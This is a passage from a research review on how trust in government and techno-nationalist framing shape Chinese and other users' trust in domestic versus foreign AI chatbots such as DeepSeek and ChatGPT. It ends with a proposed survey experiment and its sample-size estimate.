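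### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025, all of whom had recently used both domestic and foreign AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated DeepSeek 3.58 for competence and reliability and ChatGPT 3.50. The gap was wider for emotional trust, which included whether they would share their feelings and ideas with the chatbot. On that measure, DeepSeek scored 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18.

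The size of the gap depended on how much people trusted the Chinese government and its AI policies. In the table, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Type of trust | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Competence and reliability | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
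| Emotional | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Emotional | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

Chinese users who trusted their government favoured the domestic product, while those who didn't had little preference. But those who trusted the government also rated ChatGPT higher than those who didn't, so loyalty to China did not go with rejecting the American product, at least among people who had chosen to use foreign AI. This resembles Li's finding that some people are more trusting of every actor.

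Huang and colleagues think trust in institutions carries over to the AI systems those institutions regulate. It may, but the survey is correlational, and differences between DeepSeek and ChatGPT could also explain the results. DeepSeek may handle Chinese idioms better, and many people in China need special software to reach ChatGPT. The sample also leaned towards young students.

### Adding a threat

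*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026), the abstract of a seminar at the University of Hong Kong, describes the experiment that did test a national message. Cheng studied how "techno-nationalism", the habit of seeing technology as a contest between nations, affects opinions of foreign and domestic AI. In a pre-registered survey experiment, messages presenting foreign technology as a national threat significantly lowered positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect or name the country, but its cases include a domestic hardware company under sanctions that sounds like Huawei, which would make the country China.

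Cheng also analysed social media discussions. People later drew on stories about foreigners victimising the sanctioned company when they judged a foreign AI system, while they discussed a domestic system in terms of breakthroughs and pride. A grievance about one technology may therefore spread to another. In a separate experiment, Cheng kept an AI model's performance the same but attributed the model to the respondent's own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes from the three studies that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents.

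Cheng's result fits with Liu and colleagues' if a label has little effect until someone connects it to a threat. But the two studies probably took place in different countries and measured different things, so this explanation is a guess. People can also feel less positive about a foreign AI system without distrusting its developer or refusing to use the system.

A better test would randomly assign Americans to read one of four short texts by the same unnamed writer: one about winning the race with China, one about foreign attacks, one about a danger to everyone, and one on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then read the same description of a lab's products, test results and safety record, with the lab randomly identified as American, Chinese or French. They would answer separate questions about whether the lab is honest about its tests, whether its government supervises it properly, and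 whether they would use its chatbot. At the end they could choose between real chatbots for a task, because people's answers about which chatbots they would use are a poor guide to their actual choices.

Researchers need to measure trust in the American lab as well as the Chinese one to distinguish hostility to China from distrust of AI in general. If the race text lowered trust in the Chinese lab from 3.0 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, and in the American lab from 4.0 to 3.9, only 0.3 of the 0.4-point fall would be specific to the Chinese lab. Measuring trust in the French lab would show whether the text affects views of all foreign labs or only those of a rival country.

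Such an experiment would have to be large, because it compares one difference with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, it would need about 1,200 people for each combination of text and lab, or nearly 15,000 in total. Researchers could save money by dropping the French lab and one of the texts, which would leave six combinations and about 7,400 people.

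Outside the United States, the texts should not present China as the threat by default. In the British experiment on AI sovereignty, a question about dependence on American technology had five times the effect of one about China. A Chinese version would describe America as the rival and could use OpenAI or Anthropic as the foreign lab.
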